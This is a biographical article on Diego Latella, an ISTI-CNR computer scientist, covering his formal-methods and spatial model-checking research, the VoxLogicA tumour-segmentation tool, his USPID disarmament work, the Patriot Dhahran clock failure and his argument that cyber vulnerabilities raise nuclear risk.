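# Diego Latella: computer scientist at ISTI-CNR in Pisa and writer on arms control

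## Education, career and research in formal methods

Diego Latella is an Italian computer scientist who worked for the National Research Council (CNR) in Pisa from 1986 until he retired. His field is formal methods, the mathematical languages and techniques engineers use to specify a digital system and prove that it meets its specification. His writing on arms control covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. He has been National Secretary of the Unione degli Scienziati Per Il Disarmo (USPID), the Italian Union of Scientists for Disarmament.

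### Posts

This outline of his career comes from Science in the net's *Diego Latella*, an undated profile written before he retired. He graduated with honours in computer science from the University of Pisa in 1983 and stayed in the department as an associate researcher in 1984 and 1985. In 1986 he joined the CNR, where he became a senior researcher in the Formal Methods and Tools laboratory of ISTI, its institute for information science and technologies. He lectured at the university from 1988 to 2008, and has taught undergraduate courses on the ethical and social responsibility of computing professionals. In 1992 he was an academic visitor at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, which strongly influenced what he worked on next. He also helped start a European working group on formal methods for industrial critical systems, such as railway signalling, in which a software fault can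 kill people.

Latella had retired by June 2025, when he signed a mailing-list message "Formerly Senior Researcher with CNR/ISTI (retired)" (Latella, 2025). His former laboratory's staff page, CNR-ISTI's *Formal Methods and Tools (FMT)*, lists him as an "Amico ISTI" (ISTI Friend), and he has continued to publish with his former colleagues.

### What a proof about a model covers

The Formal Methods and Tools Laboratory traces its subject back to mathematical logic. An engineer writes a model of the system (its possible states and the steps between them) and, separately, a property in a logical language, for instance that every request eventually gets a reply. Model checking automatically decides whether the model satisfies the property. In the simplest case, the program visits every state the model can reach. It then reports either that the property holds or a counterexample, which is a step-by-step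 run in which the property fails. The engineer can replay that run to find the fault.

A system of ten components with ten states each has ten billion possible combinations of states, and each further component multiplies that number by ten. This problem is known as state explosion, and Latella spent a good part of his career working on ways around it.

Suppose a model checker proves that no two trains in a model of a signalling system ever enter the same section of track. The proof covers every sequence of events the model allows, which no amount of testing could do, but it covers only the model. If the model is based on the assumption that a track sensor always reports a train, and a real sensor fails, the trains may still collide even though the theorem remains true. The proof also doesn't rule out accidents caused by code that departs from the model, or by a danger that nobody wrote down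 as a property. "Verified" therefore always means "verified against this model and this specification", and somebody has to argue on other grounds that both fit the world.

That wider argument belongs to dependability, a system's ability to deliver a service that its users can justifiably trust. A proof of correctness is one ground for trust. Another is evidence about how often parts fail and what the system does when they fail, which usually calls for a probability rather than a yes or no. The entry *Diego Latella* in dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science, lists several of his papers on dependability between 1999 and 2004. He worked with Andrea Bondavalli and others on analysing dependability in the early phases of design, and with Joost-Pieter Katoen and Mieke Massink on model checking it for wireless group communication. Two papers from 2000, written with Stefania Gnesi and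 others, concern the validation of a safety-critical railway control system. One of them allows for "Byzantine" errors, in which a faulty component sends contradictory information to different partners. Adding failures to the model and checking it again is also how the method can address the sensor problem, though this works only for failures that someone has thought of.

### From protocols to crowds

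Latella worked mainly on process algebra through most of the 1990s. A process algebra is a small language for describing a system as components that perform actions, combined by operators such as "then", "or" and "in parallel with". It also has laws for deciding when two descriptions represent the same behaviour. His early papers, with Tommaso Bolognesi and Fosca Giannotti, are about LOTOS, a process-algebraic language for specifying communication protocols.

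Latella worked with the Twente group of Ed Brinksma, Rom Langerak and Katoen on adding time and probability to process algebra. A plain process algebra can express that a reply follows a request, but not that it comes within ten milliseconds or 99 times in 100. The first joint paper appeared in 1993, the year after Latella's visit. They worked in a "causality-based" setting, where the model records which events depend on which. The more common approach treats two independent events as if they happened in one order or the other, so it has to consider both orders. In 2024 Brinksma, Langerak, Latella and Massink looked back on the collaboration in a paper whose subtitle refers to ten papers "with Pisa and Twente".

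Massink is named on all but three of the items that dblp lists under Latella's name from 2002 to 2024. The exceptions are an edited volume, a book chapter and an extended abstract that Latella wrote alone. Around 2000 Latella and Massink, often with Gnesi, gave a precise meaning to statecharts, the diagrams many software engineers use to draw a system's behaviour, so that a model checker could analyse them. Maurice ter Beek, who now heads the laboratory, joined them from 2004 for a series of studies on thinkteam, a commercial groupware product. Latella and Massink returned to process algebras with random timing in work with Rocco De Nicola and Michele Loreti, this time for mobile systems and networked services. In 2013 they published a uniform way of defining such languages.

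From about 2010 Latella and Massink worked with Jane Hillston, Luca Bortolussi, Michael Harrison and others on models of much larger systems, including crowds leaving a building in an emergency, foraging ants and swarms of robots. Researchers call these collective adaptive systems: many interacting parts, each acting mostly on what is near it, with a global behaviour that no single part controls. State explosion makes it infeasible to check every state of such a system, since a thousand robots with three possible states each have $3^{1000}$ joint configurations. But if the robots are interchangeable, a model only needs to track the share of them in each state, and in a large population those shares change almost predictably. A mean-field model therefore keeps three numbers and a rule for updating them. FlyFast, a model checker that Latella, Loreti and Massink presented in 2017, works on this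 principle. Its results are approximate, and the approximation is worst for small populations. In 2018 Latella and Massink published a refined version with Nicolas Gast.

Averaging has a second drawback, which led to the work for which the Pisa group is now best known. In *Specifying and Verifying Properties of Space*, Ciancia, Latella and colleagues (2014) gave the example of a bicycle-sharing scheme with twice as many parking slots as bicycles. A model that ignores where the stations are gives a very low chance of finding one completely full or empty. Real users often find full and empty stations, because some are near popular places. Proving properties of the averaged model would not reveal this, so the model needed to include the stations' locations.

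### A logic for space

In their 2014 paper, Vincenzo Ciancia, Latella, Loreti and Massink introduced the Spatial Logic for Closure Spaces (SLCS). Its operators describe what is nearby and what can be reached, whereas those of temporal logic, the usual language of model checking, describe what happens later. Spatial model checking applies ordinary model checking to points in space, such as the pixels of an image, instead of moments in time.

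Logicians had interpreted such languages over topological spaces since Alfred Tarski, but topology suits grids and graphs badly. The group used a weaker structure. A closure space is a set of points $X$ with an operator $\mathcal{C}$ that enlarges sets of points and obeys three laws:

$$\mathcal{C}(\emptyset)=\emptyset,\qquad A\subseteq\mathcal{C}(A),\qquad \mathcal{C}(A\cup B)=\mathcal{C}(A)\cup\mathcal{C}(B).$$

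On an image, $\mathcal{C}(A)$ is $A$ plus all the pixels next to it. Topology adds a fourth law, $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{C}(A))=\mathcal{C}(A)$, under which enlarging a set twice gives the same result as enlarging it once. This fails on a grid, where the second enlargement adds the neighbours' neighbours. Dropping the law lets one theory cover continuous space, road networks and digital images.

The most characteristic operator is "surrounded", written $\mathcal{S}$, which in 2014 was called "until" after the temporal operator. *Model Checking Spatial Logics for Closure Spaces* (Ciancia, Latella and colleagues, 2016) defines it in terms of paths. A point $x$ satisfies $\phi_1\,\mathcal{S}\,\phi_2$ if $x$ satisfies $\phi_1$ and every path from $x$ that reaches a point where $\phi_1$ fails meets a point where $\phi_2$ holds, after the path's start and at or before the point where $\phi_1$ fails.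 Informally, no path can leave the $\phi_1$ area without passing through $\phi_2$.

An example picture has three rows and seven columns of pixels, each blue (B), red (R) or white (.). As in the 2016 paper, each pixel has up to four neighbours: left, right, above and below.

```
      1  2  3  4  5  6  7
  a   .  R  R  .  R  R  .
  b   R  B  B  R  B  B  .
  c   .  R  R  .  R  R  .
```

Only blue pixels can satisfy $\mathit{blue}\,\mathcal{S}\,\mathit{red}$, so there are four candidates. Pixels b2 and b3 satisfy it because every path out of the blue area from them leads onto a red pixel. Pixel b6 fails because the pixel to its right is white. Pixel b5 touches no white pixel, but it also fails, because the path b5, b6, b7 leaves the blue area without crossing red. Whether a pixel satisfies the formula therefore depends on its whole surroundings and cannot be determined from its neighbours alone.

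The 2014 algorithm of Ciancia and colleagues finds this by working backwards. It starts with all the blue pixels as candidates and looks at the pixels just outside the blue and red areas, here the seven white ones. It removes any candidate next to one of these, which is b6, and then any candidate next to a removed pixel, which is b5. The next round removes nothing, so the procedure stops with b2 and b3. Each pixel is removed at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the image, the number of links between pixels and the length of the formula. In an early trial on a street map of Pisa with about 250,000 pixels, the prototype took about ten seconds on a laptop to pick out the area enclosed by main streets around a railway station.

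The example also shows how much the result depends on the model. If pixels that touch diagonally count as neighbours, as they do in the group's later tools, b2 gains white neighbours at a1 and c1. Both b2 and b3 can then escape, and the formula holds nowhere in the picture. The checker's answer is correct for each model. In an entirely blue image, every pixel satisfies "blue surrounded by red", because no path leaves blue. Excluding that case requires an extra clause in the formula.

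### Brain tumours

The best-known application is medical. With Gina Belmonte, who worked at a hospital in Siena, the group turned to outlining tumours on magnetic resonance scans, a step in planning radiotherapy. In *VoxLogicA*, Belmonte, Ciancia and colleagues (2018) presented a spatial model checker of the same name for two- and three-dimensional images. It took 15 seconds to run a three-dimensional analysis that had taken their earlier general-purpose checker about half an hour. Part of the gain came from never computing the same sub-formula twice, which in some cases reduced the number of sub-formulas to compute from around a million to around a hundred.

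A user of VoxLogicA writes down what a tumour looks like. For glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, the program follows roughly these steps. It first sets aside the background, which consists of dark voxels connected to the edge of the image through other dark voxels. It ranks the remaining voxels by brightness, because absolute intensities differ between scanners. The brightest 7 per cent form the core, after a filter has removed small specks. The program then uses a lower threshold to find the swelling around the core, and extends the core into the parts of that region that touch it. A doctor can read these steps and change any they disagree with.

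Belmonte and colleagues tested VoxLogicA on the 2017 edition of BraTS, a yearly competition in brain tumour segmentation, using 211 scans outlined by human experts. They reported accuracy similar to that of the best methods entered that year, some of which used machine learning. The usual score is the Dice index, $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$ for a computed region $A$ and an expert's region $B$, which is 1 for perfect overlap and 0 for none. *VoxLogicA UI* (2025), a paper on a graphical interface for the tool, gives VoxLogicA's score as 90 per cent and its running time as five to ten seconds per image of 9 million points.

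A later run came out lower. Belmonte, Bussi and colleagues (2026), in *VoxLogicA2*, presented a successor that can call neural networks from within a logical specification; Latella is not among its authors. They ran the old recipe on 20 cases from BraTS 2020 and got a mean Dice index of 0.83. The 20 cases include some outliers, and they report considerably better scores on larger sets. Choosing the second threshold separately for each patient raised the mean to 0.86, the same as a neural network that they had trained on 50 other cases. That comparison flatters the logic a little, because the per-patient threshold was the one that best matched the expert's outline, and with a new patient there is no outline to match. (It is unfair in the other direction as well, since the network saw four kinds of scan and the logical recipe used one.)

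When there is no expert outline, they use the network's prediction to choose the threshold. The resulting regions agree with the network's at 0.85, so two quite different methods find nearly the same tumour, and one of them provides readable reasons. But the score measures only agreement with the network, and a recipe tuned to the network may repeat its errors. Human experts are also an imperfect standard. Belmonte and colleagues cite variability of about 20 per cent when one expert repeats an outline and 28 per cent between experts.

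The model checker VoxLogicA determines exactly which voxels satisfy the formula. Whether the formula describes a tumour is a medical question, which could only be answered by comparing the output with doctors' drawings, case by case.

### Polyhedra, mazes and ghosts

By the end of his CNR years, Latella's research was almost entirely on spatial logic. Of the twenty most recent items in *Latella, Diego*, CNR's record of his publications, seventeen concern spatial logics or tools for them. The other three are the retrospective on Twente, a project report and a chapter on artificial intelligence.

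Two lines of research continued into his retirement. One replaces pixels with polyhedra, solid shapes assembled from simple pieces, which suit continuous objects better than a grid does. His main partners on the theory were Nick Bezhanishvili and David Gabelaia. In *Practical Exploration of Polyhedral Model Checking* (2025), Andriaccio, Ciancia, Latella and colleagues tried the approach on selected examples, feeding the result of one check back into the model as a label for the next.

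The other line is minimisation, which Latella had pursued for years with Erik de Vink of Eindhoven University of Technology. It addresses the old problem of size by merging pixels that satisfy exactly the same formulas of the logic, since a checker has no need to treat them separately. *Spatial Model Checking of Images via Minimised Models and Branching Bisimilarity* (Ciancia, Groote et al., June 2026) shows how to do this efficiently. Latella, listed as retired, is one of its five authors. The method translates the image into a labelled transition system, the kind of state-and-step model used in process algebra. Two pixels are spatially equivalent exactly when their states are branching bisimilar, an older notion of equivalence for which fast algorithms already exist. The paper proves the translation correct. The translation also connects Latella's spatial work to the theory he studied in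 his first decade of research.

A maze of 64 million pixels shrinks to seven states, which represent the exit, the walls, two kinds of starting point and three kinds of corridor: those that lead to only a starting point, to both a starting point and the exit, or to neither. A scene from the video game Pac-Man shrinks to 35 states. From the smaller graph, the team noticed that every ghost has an eye whose blue part does not touch the black background, and they used this to write a formula that picks out only the ghosts.

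Checking the largest maze took 0.22 seconds on the reduced model and 3.85 seconds with VoxLogicA on the full image, about 17 times as long. For a television test pattern, the full image took 25 times as long. These times exclude preparation. Encoding and minimising the largest maze took the prototype more than ten minutes, most of it spent reading and writing very large files, and saved less than four seconds on the check. Ciancia and colleagues expect a better-integrated version to remove much of that overhead. They also point out that a reduced model can be reused for any number of later checks, so for now the method makes sense for someone who needs to run a great many on one image.

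## How he came to work on disarmament

Latella's research, such as his work on outlining tumours and solving mazes, has little to do with weapons. He began working on disarmament alongside it in the 1980s, and he gives an ethical reason for doing so. According to his profile on Science in the net, he is convinced that researchers must strive for the just and ethical application of their results as well as for scientific excellence, because their privileged position makes them responsible for how their research affects society.

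### What researchers answer for

Latella does not explain in that profile what the privilege is. Presumably he means that researchers choose much of what they work on, often with public money, and can see earlier than most people what a technique might do.

Latella's principle requires more than avoiding misconduct. An engineer who designs a missile's guidance system may report every test honestly and credit every collaborator, but she still has to ask what the missile is for.

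It also goes beyond obeying a professional code, though the gap here is narrower. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American computing society to which he has belonged, tells members to avoid harm. In *June 8 Talk on the ACM Code of Ethics*, Latella (2020) passed on an invitation to hear two experts discuss the code, so he evidently thinks it worth knowing. But a member can comply with a code written by others and do nothing more. Many of Latella's messages to the same mailing list, run by an internet research centre in Turin, end with a passage from a 1986 essay by Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who became a critic of artificial intelligence. Weizenbaum wanted his colleagues to keep asking themselves, "What is the final application and use of the products of my work?" Nobody can answer that by looking up a rule, and the answer may change years after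 the work is finished.

This principle does not easily extend to nuclear weapons, because if researchers are responsible only for the effects of their own results, someone who proves theorems about images has little responsibility for them. Latella's responsibility must come from the privileged position, since he knows how digital systems fail and nuclear forces depend on such systems. But this turns the principle into a duty to speak about other people's work, which is more contentious.

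The obvious objection is that technical skill gives no authority on policy. A person who finds a fault in warning software has no special standing on whether a country should keep nuclear weapons, which depends on deterrence, alliances, money and how much risk the public will accept. A scientist's prestige can also lend weight to his politics. In a talk printed in *40 anni di USPID, 20° conferenza internazionale di Castiglioncello* (Clavarino and Gallo, 2023), the physicist Roberto Fieschi, one of USPID's founders, admitted that he had mixed rigorous information with propaganda when he first took the nuclear question into schools and public meetings, decades before USPID existed.

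Latella recommended a primer by the British scholar Andrew Futter, *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology*, in a mailing-list post of the same name. He wrote that computer scientists should start to take a more active part in the discussion, and quoted Futter's view that academics and professionals "must educate policymakers on these technologies and the risks that they involve". The post suggests a division of labour in which experts explain how the systems can fail and governments decide what to do about it.

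That seems right, but it doesn't cover everything USPID does. Its *Comunicato sulla guerra in Ucraina* (2022) condemned the Russian invasion and called for an immediate ceasefire and a return to diplomacy. Latella circulated the statement and asked colleagues to spread it. The members were entitled to speak, but they had no more authority than other citizens on whether a ceasefire was the right demand in March 2022, because that is not a question about software or physics.

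### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and USPID

Latella began by joining Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which American computer scientists had set up in the early 1980s out of concern about computers and nuclear war. He took part in its activities from that decade, as did Luca Simoncini, also at the CNR in Pisa, and Norberto Patrignani of the computer manufacturer Olivetti. He raised the same concern with undergraduates in his courses on the responsibilities of computing professionals. It also had some place in his job, since the FMT Lab's *Formal Methods and Tools Laboratory* page lists computer ethics among the group's areas of activity.

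USPID was a physicists' organisation in origin. In Fieschi's account, the young physicist Paolo Cotta-Ramusino telephoned him in the summer of 1982 to propose an Italian association on nuclear arms, and that October the people they had recruited met during a physics congress in Perugia and drafted a statute. They adapted the name from the American Union of Concerned Scientists. The United States was about to station new medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe, including at Comiso in Sicily, in response to Soviet SS-20s. Nearly all the promoters were on the left, and they worked hard to keep the more pro-American minority, above all Edoardo Amaldi, Italy's most respected physicist. Because members disagreed about the missiles, Fieschi recalled, a group of experts wrote a paper setting out the arguments for and against. (Clavarino and Gallo date its delivery to Italy's president to November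 1981, before USPID existed, so he may have credited the association with something its future members did earlier.)

USPID's stated purpose is to provide information and analysis on arms control and disarmament. Its members regard this as a moral imperative for scientists, which is close to Latella's own reason for working on disarmament. The association briefs members of parliament and the government, and has held an international conference at Castiglioncello, on the Tuscan coast, every other year since 1985.

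USPID works closely with the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which have brought scientists together to discuss nuclear danger since 1957, including from opposite sides in the Cold War. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat, whom Latella quotes at the foot of his messages. Francesco Calogero, who had helped start USPID, accepted the prize for Pugwash as its Secretary General. Cotta-Ramusino, also from USPID, later held the same post.

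A third body is the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts (ISODARCO), which Amaldi and the physicist Carlo Schaerf founded in 1966 to run courses on security and arms control. USPID's *Short Biographies* (2019), a booklet for that year's Castiglioncello conference, lists Latella on ISODARCO's board of directors. He has helped organise its courses on "cyberwar and netwar", according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's directory entry *Unione degli Scienziati Per Il Disarmo*. As a computer scientist working mostly with physicists, he had something to add on this subject.

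Latella became USPID's National Secretary in 2010 or 2011. The 2019 booklet lists him in the post "since 2010" but gives the term of his predecessor, the Bari physicist Nicola Cufaro Petroni, as 2002 to 2011. The consortium's directory repeats both dates. Such dates are generally a little imprecise in USPID's records. The term of Francesco Lenci, an earlier secretary, ends in 1990 in the booklet but in 1992 in Clavarino and Gallo.

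Latella's term as National Secretary ended between October 2019 and 15 March 2022, when the letterhead of the Ukraine statement listed Francesco Forti, a physicist at the University of Pisa, in that office. Forti still held the post in June 2026, according to the programme of *Proliferazione/ Non-Proliferazione Nucleare, Oggi* (2026), a conference at Italy's national academy, the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei. The consortium's directory is out of date and still names Latella. He remains active in both associations, and another Lincei programme lists him as "USPID e ISODARCO" for a joint talk on AI and cyber vulnerabilities in command and control.

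Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology from Naples who has also written with Latella, was another speaker in that talk. Tamburrini coordinated the first European project on the ethics of robotics, and belongs to USPID, ISODARCO and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of researchers founded in 2009 that seeks limits on robotic weapons. Latella appears not to belong to ICRAC, since its list of members doesn't include him and his biographies don't mention it. His institutional link to the subject of robotic weapons is USPID, which is a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

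### The Pisa group and the reading list

Pisa was a good place for a computer scientist with these interests. Lenci, who ran USPID in its early years, was a biophysicist at the CNR there and directed its biophysics institute from 1990 to 2002. *L'Unione degli scienziati per il disarmo e il pacifismo italiano* (Espinoza, 2026) describes how the research, teaching and public lectures of USPID's Pisa members helped peace studies gain academic recognition. The University of Pisa founded an interdisciplinary centre for peace studies in 1998.

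Latella was also active in GI-STS, an interdisciplinary group on science, technology and society at the CNR's Pisa campus. On 27 May 2021 the group held a webinar in cooperation with Pugwash, USPID, the university's peace centre and Latella's own institute. Latella (2021) announced the programme in *Cyber-security, Nuclear Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. He opened the meeting with the president of the campus, Antonello Provenzale. Domenico Laforenza, who had directed the CNR institute that runs Italy's internet domain registry, spoke on protecting critical infrastructure. Beyza Unal of Chatham House, the London policy institute, spoke on how far nuclear forces depend on computer networks and satellites, and how this affects strategic stability. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. The webinar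 was open to anyone, which fit Latella's argument that experts should explain such systems to the public.

The reading list on USPID's page *Computers, National Security, War, and Civil Rights* is a more lasting effort of the same kind. Latella pointed colleagues to the list in *Focus on Human Control* (2020), while he was in office. It covers autonomous weapons, cyber weapons, government cyber-security programmes and their effects on civil rights, with entries up to April 2021. Much of the material comes from official bodies and policy institutes, including American government auditors, the Pentagon's science advisers and the UN's disarmament research institute.

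The list also gives some evidence that USPID's "information" is more than advocacy, though overall it favours restraint. Alongside Tamburrini and Amoroso's case against autonomous weapons, it includes an army officer's article arguing that a ban is not the answer, and another on whether AI weapons could reduce civilian harm.

Some entries come from Latella's own circle. Gian Piero Siroli, a USPID member at the University of Bologna, wrote on cyberwar and, with a co-author, on mass surveillance. A Swiss radio documentary from March 2018, *L'arma che uccideva da sola* ("The weapon that killed by itself"), features interviews with Tamburrini and Latella. The Italian foreign ministry promoted a 2020 report on autonomous weapons, and USPID worked on it with Archivio Disarmo, a peace research institute in Rome. Latella has written for that institute's journal, whose contributors share his theme.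 In February 2026, just after the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads expired, Battistelli (2026) discussed the role of scientists in responding to the collapse of arms control in *La responsabilità degli scienziati per il disarmo tra Nucleare e Intelligenza Artificiale*.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

In 2006 Latella published an article on a weapon failure that concerned both of his fields, computer science and arms control. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error in a clock.

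GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992) explains how the system tracks a missile. When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The system then searches only that area, called the range gate. An error in the time moves the gate away from the missile.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 1/10, and in binary 1/10 never ends:

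$$0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011\ldots_2$$

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the number off. GAO's figures correspond to a stored value about 0.0000000954 too small. The loss is negligible for a single tick, but it grows with the count. A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the error in the time was

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.34\ \text{seconds}.$$

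GAO calculated what this did to the range gate:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply that the target was moving at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as Mach 5, or roughly 1,700 metres per second, which would make the shift after 100 hours closer to 575 metres. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, so at either speed it was searching the wrong part of the sky.

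Formal methods could have exposed this error only if the model had included the 24-bit arithmetic, rather than an exact clock, and someone had specified that the target must stay inside the gate however long the system runs. The Patriot's designers had expected it to face aircraft in Europe and to operate for only a few hours in one place. With that assumption in the specification, the software might well have passed verification. The army then left batteries running at fixed sites, against missiles more than twice as fast as the aircraft the system was designed to stop.

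The army had warning of the problem from Israeli crews' data recorders, which they had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had declined to do the same for fear of causing a shutdown. On 11 February the Patriot project office received the Israeli data, which showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials assumed other users didn't run the system for that long, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. It reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack.

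In the meantime, on 21 February, the office had sent users a message that "very long run times" could offset the target, but didn't say how long that was. Latella wants computer scientists to supply this sort of fact, and here the calculation was simple. A shift of 20 per cent in eight hours is 2.5 per cent an hour, and the system lost its target at 50 per cent, so the limit was about 20 hours. GAO found that officials had not used the Israeli data to work this out. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero.

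## His argument on cyber attacks and nuclear war

Latella's work on cyber attacks deals with enemies who look for software faults like the one that made the Patriot battery at Dhahran fail, though no enemy had tampered with that system's software. He argues that complex digital systems, including military ones, contain flaws that attackers can use, and that in nuclear-armed states these flaws make nuclear war more likely.

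Latella makes this argument in the third chapter of *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* (Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2025), a report by Archivio Disarmo and USPID that the Italian foreign ministry funded. The chapter draws partly on his 2021 article in Archivio Disarmo's journal on computer security, nuclear weapons and strategic stability. Much of his evidence comes from GAO, the congressional auditor that investigated the Dhahran failure.

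### Why the flaws are there

Latella's explanation is mainly economic. Digital systems have grown more complex and their designers do not always use adequate methods, so the systems sometimes behave in unexpected ways. Makers could remove many flaws during design, but that costs money, so most wait until someone reports a flaw, then correct the software or withdraw the hardware.

This works badly for a buyer with enemies. Someone who finds a flaw may not report it, because a flaw unknown to the maker can be used to build a cyber weapon or sold on the dark web. The correction may also introduce new flaws, or come too late, as it did at Dhahran. Latella adds that an adversary can insert malicious code while a system is still being produced.

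Patching software after release can be reasonable for a phone app, because most flaws do little harm and a quick fix takes far less work than a proof of correctness. It is harder to justify when one failure could be catastrophic or when the owner cannot install an update quickly. Nuclear forces probably meet both conditions, so Latella's complaint is strongest for the systems that concern him most.

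### What the American auditors found

His most direct evidence comes from tests of the Pentagon's own security. He cites a 2013 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, on the "red teams" of hackers the department employs to test its defences. By his account, they could make every military exercise fail using quite unsophisticated tools. He also cites GAO's 2018 finding that Pentagon testers had discovered mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. Both studies are several years old, and Latella notes that GAO has since recorded some uneven progress.

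His largest number needs more care. He writes that the Defense Department suffered more than 12,000 attacks between 2015 and 2021. His source, GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), counts 12,077 "incidents", which the department defines as actions through computer networks with an actual or potentially adverse effect. The total can therefore include cases in which no harm followed. "Attacks" is not far off, though, since almost all the incidents involved malicious software, and GAO itself offers the number as evidence that the department is a target of cyber attacks. (Latella's figure of 97.78 per cent for malicious software is GAO's, but it applies to 11,908 incidents, because GAO left out 169 with unreliable records.)

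The trend is less alarming than the total, because the department's security organisations reported 3,880 incidents in 2015 but only 948 in 2021. Officials attributed this fall of about three-quarters to better defences. Latella gives both figures but not the officials' explanation. The count depends on the reporting, however, and GAO found the reporting poor. Ninety-one per cent of reports lacked the date of discovery, and 68 per cent lacked the route by which the incident happened. This was partly because the central database required only 13 of the 46 pieces of information that are mandatory under the department's manual. Two of the 24 security organisations had entered 69 per cent of the incidents, perhaps because they were attacked more often, or only because they reported more of their incidents.

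Two of Latella's other figures are narrower than he suggests. He writes that the security organisations had no evidence of notifying the right leaders about 47 per cent of the incidents. GAO estimated this from a sample, with a margin of ten percentage points either way, and only for 2015 to 2020. When someone had assessed an incident's effect on operations, an estimated 81 per cent of cases had evidence of notification, so the failures were concentrated among incidents that nobody had assessed. He also reports that 29 of 30 critical incidents did not produce the special report that commanders should receive. Those 30 came from eight organisations that GAO had selected, not from the whole department. The gaps in reporting still support his remark that nobody can be sure these were the only incidents.

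For nuclear weapons, Latella relies on GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), an audit of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads. GAO looked for six management practices: assigning responsibilities, setting a strategy for cyber risk, keeping policies up to date, assessing risks, listing safeguards that several systems can share, and planning continuous monitoring. The results differed greatly among the agency's three digital environments.

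| Environment | What it includes | Practices NNSA had fully implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional IT | Computers used to design weapons | 4 of 6 |
| Operational technology | Manufacturing equipment and building controls | 0 of 6 |
| Nuclear weapons IT | Digital parts in or in contact with a weapon | 1 of 6 |

Latella reports the first and last rows accurately. On manufacturing equipment he is milder than GAO, since he mentions progress and leaves out the zero. He is a little harsh on the contractors that run NNSA's sites when he says they only "partially" adopted three of the practices. On one of these, assigning responsibilities, two of the seven contractors had done everything and four had done more than half. He also translates GAO's word for their checks on subcontractors, "inconsistent", as *inconsistente*, which means "without substance" in Italian. GAO meant that the checks were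 uneven. Three of the seven contractors did not think such checks were part of their contract.

The zero for manufacturing equipment is serious because this equipment includes thousands of testers whose readings NNSA uses as evidence that a weapon is reliable. GAO found that the agency was managing all of the equipment under rules written for traditional IT, although industrial machines may lack passwords, encryption and error logs. Officials estimated that there were more than 200,000 pieces of such equipment. After three years, they still described their effort to secure it as in its "inception" phase, and the 2023 budget request included one additional staff member for this work. In a follow-up audit, GAO reported that the agency had not fully carried out any of its recommendations by May 2023.

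However, for its 2022 audit of how NNSA manages cyber risk, GAO read documents and interviewed officials but did not try to break into any systems. NNSA fell short on policies, for example, partly because it had not reviewed a directive for nearly five years, when its own rules required a review every three. An overdue review is a bad sign, but it doesn't show that an attacker could tamper with a warhead.

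The age of the weapons also gives some protection. The current American warheads are Cold War designs, and GAO notes that they contain relatively little digital technology. Latella accepts this but answers that new weapons, due to enter the stockpile from 2030, may contain much more. He had made a similar point in the January 2022 issue of the same journal, *Scienza e Pace* (Amoroso, Calogero and colleagues, 2022), when he reviewed *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* by Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford University. He wrote that digital components are replacing analogue mechanisms across the nuclear forces and will certainly bring vulnerabilities. In a mailing-list post about an article by Lin, Latella remarked that some of the article's points about replacing old systems apply to any digital system.

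These audits have a larger limitation as evidence about the war Latella fears. NNSA is responsible for warheads and bombs, but missiles, bombers and most of NC3 belong to the Defense Department. The details of that department's incidents are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 12,077 affected a nuclear system. Latella's evidence on NC3 itself is thinner, consisting mainly of a congressional commission's advice in 2023 that the Pentagon keep giving priority to the cyber defence of these systems, and the incidents Lin describes in his book.

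Almost all of this evidence is American, as Latella concedes in a footnote. He writes that there is no reason to think other countries are in a different position, but that data on them are harder to find. He noted the same limit in Lin's book when he recommended it to colleagues in a December 2021 post, *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*. His assumption about other countries is reasonable, because firms everywhere are under pressure to save money on design. Still, a country with older or more isolated systems might be safer than the United States, and one without public auditors might be in more danger.

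### How a cyber attack could lead to nuclear use

Latella describes a direct and an indirect link between cyber attacks and nuclear war. The direct link, which he calls "only potential", comes from American policy. The United States has said it would consider using nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances", which could include major non-nuclear strategic attacks. Latella points out that civilian infrastructure and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) now depend on digital technology, so a cyber attack on either could count as a strategic attack and provoke a nuclear response.

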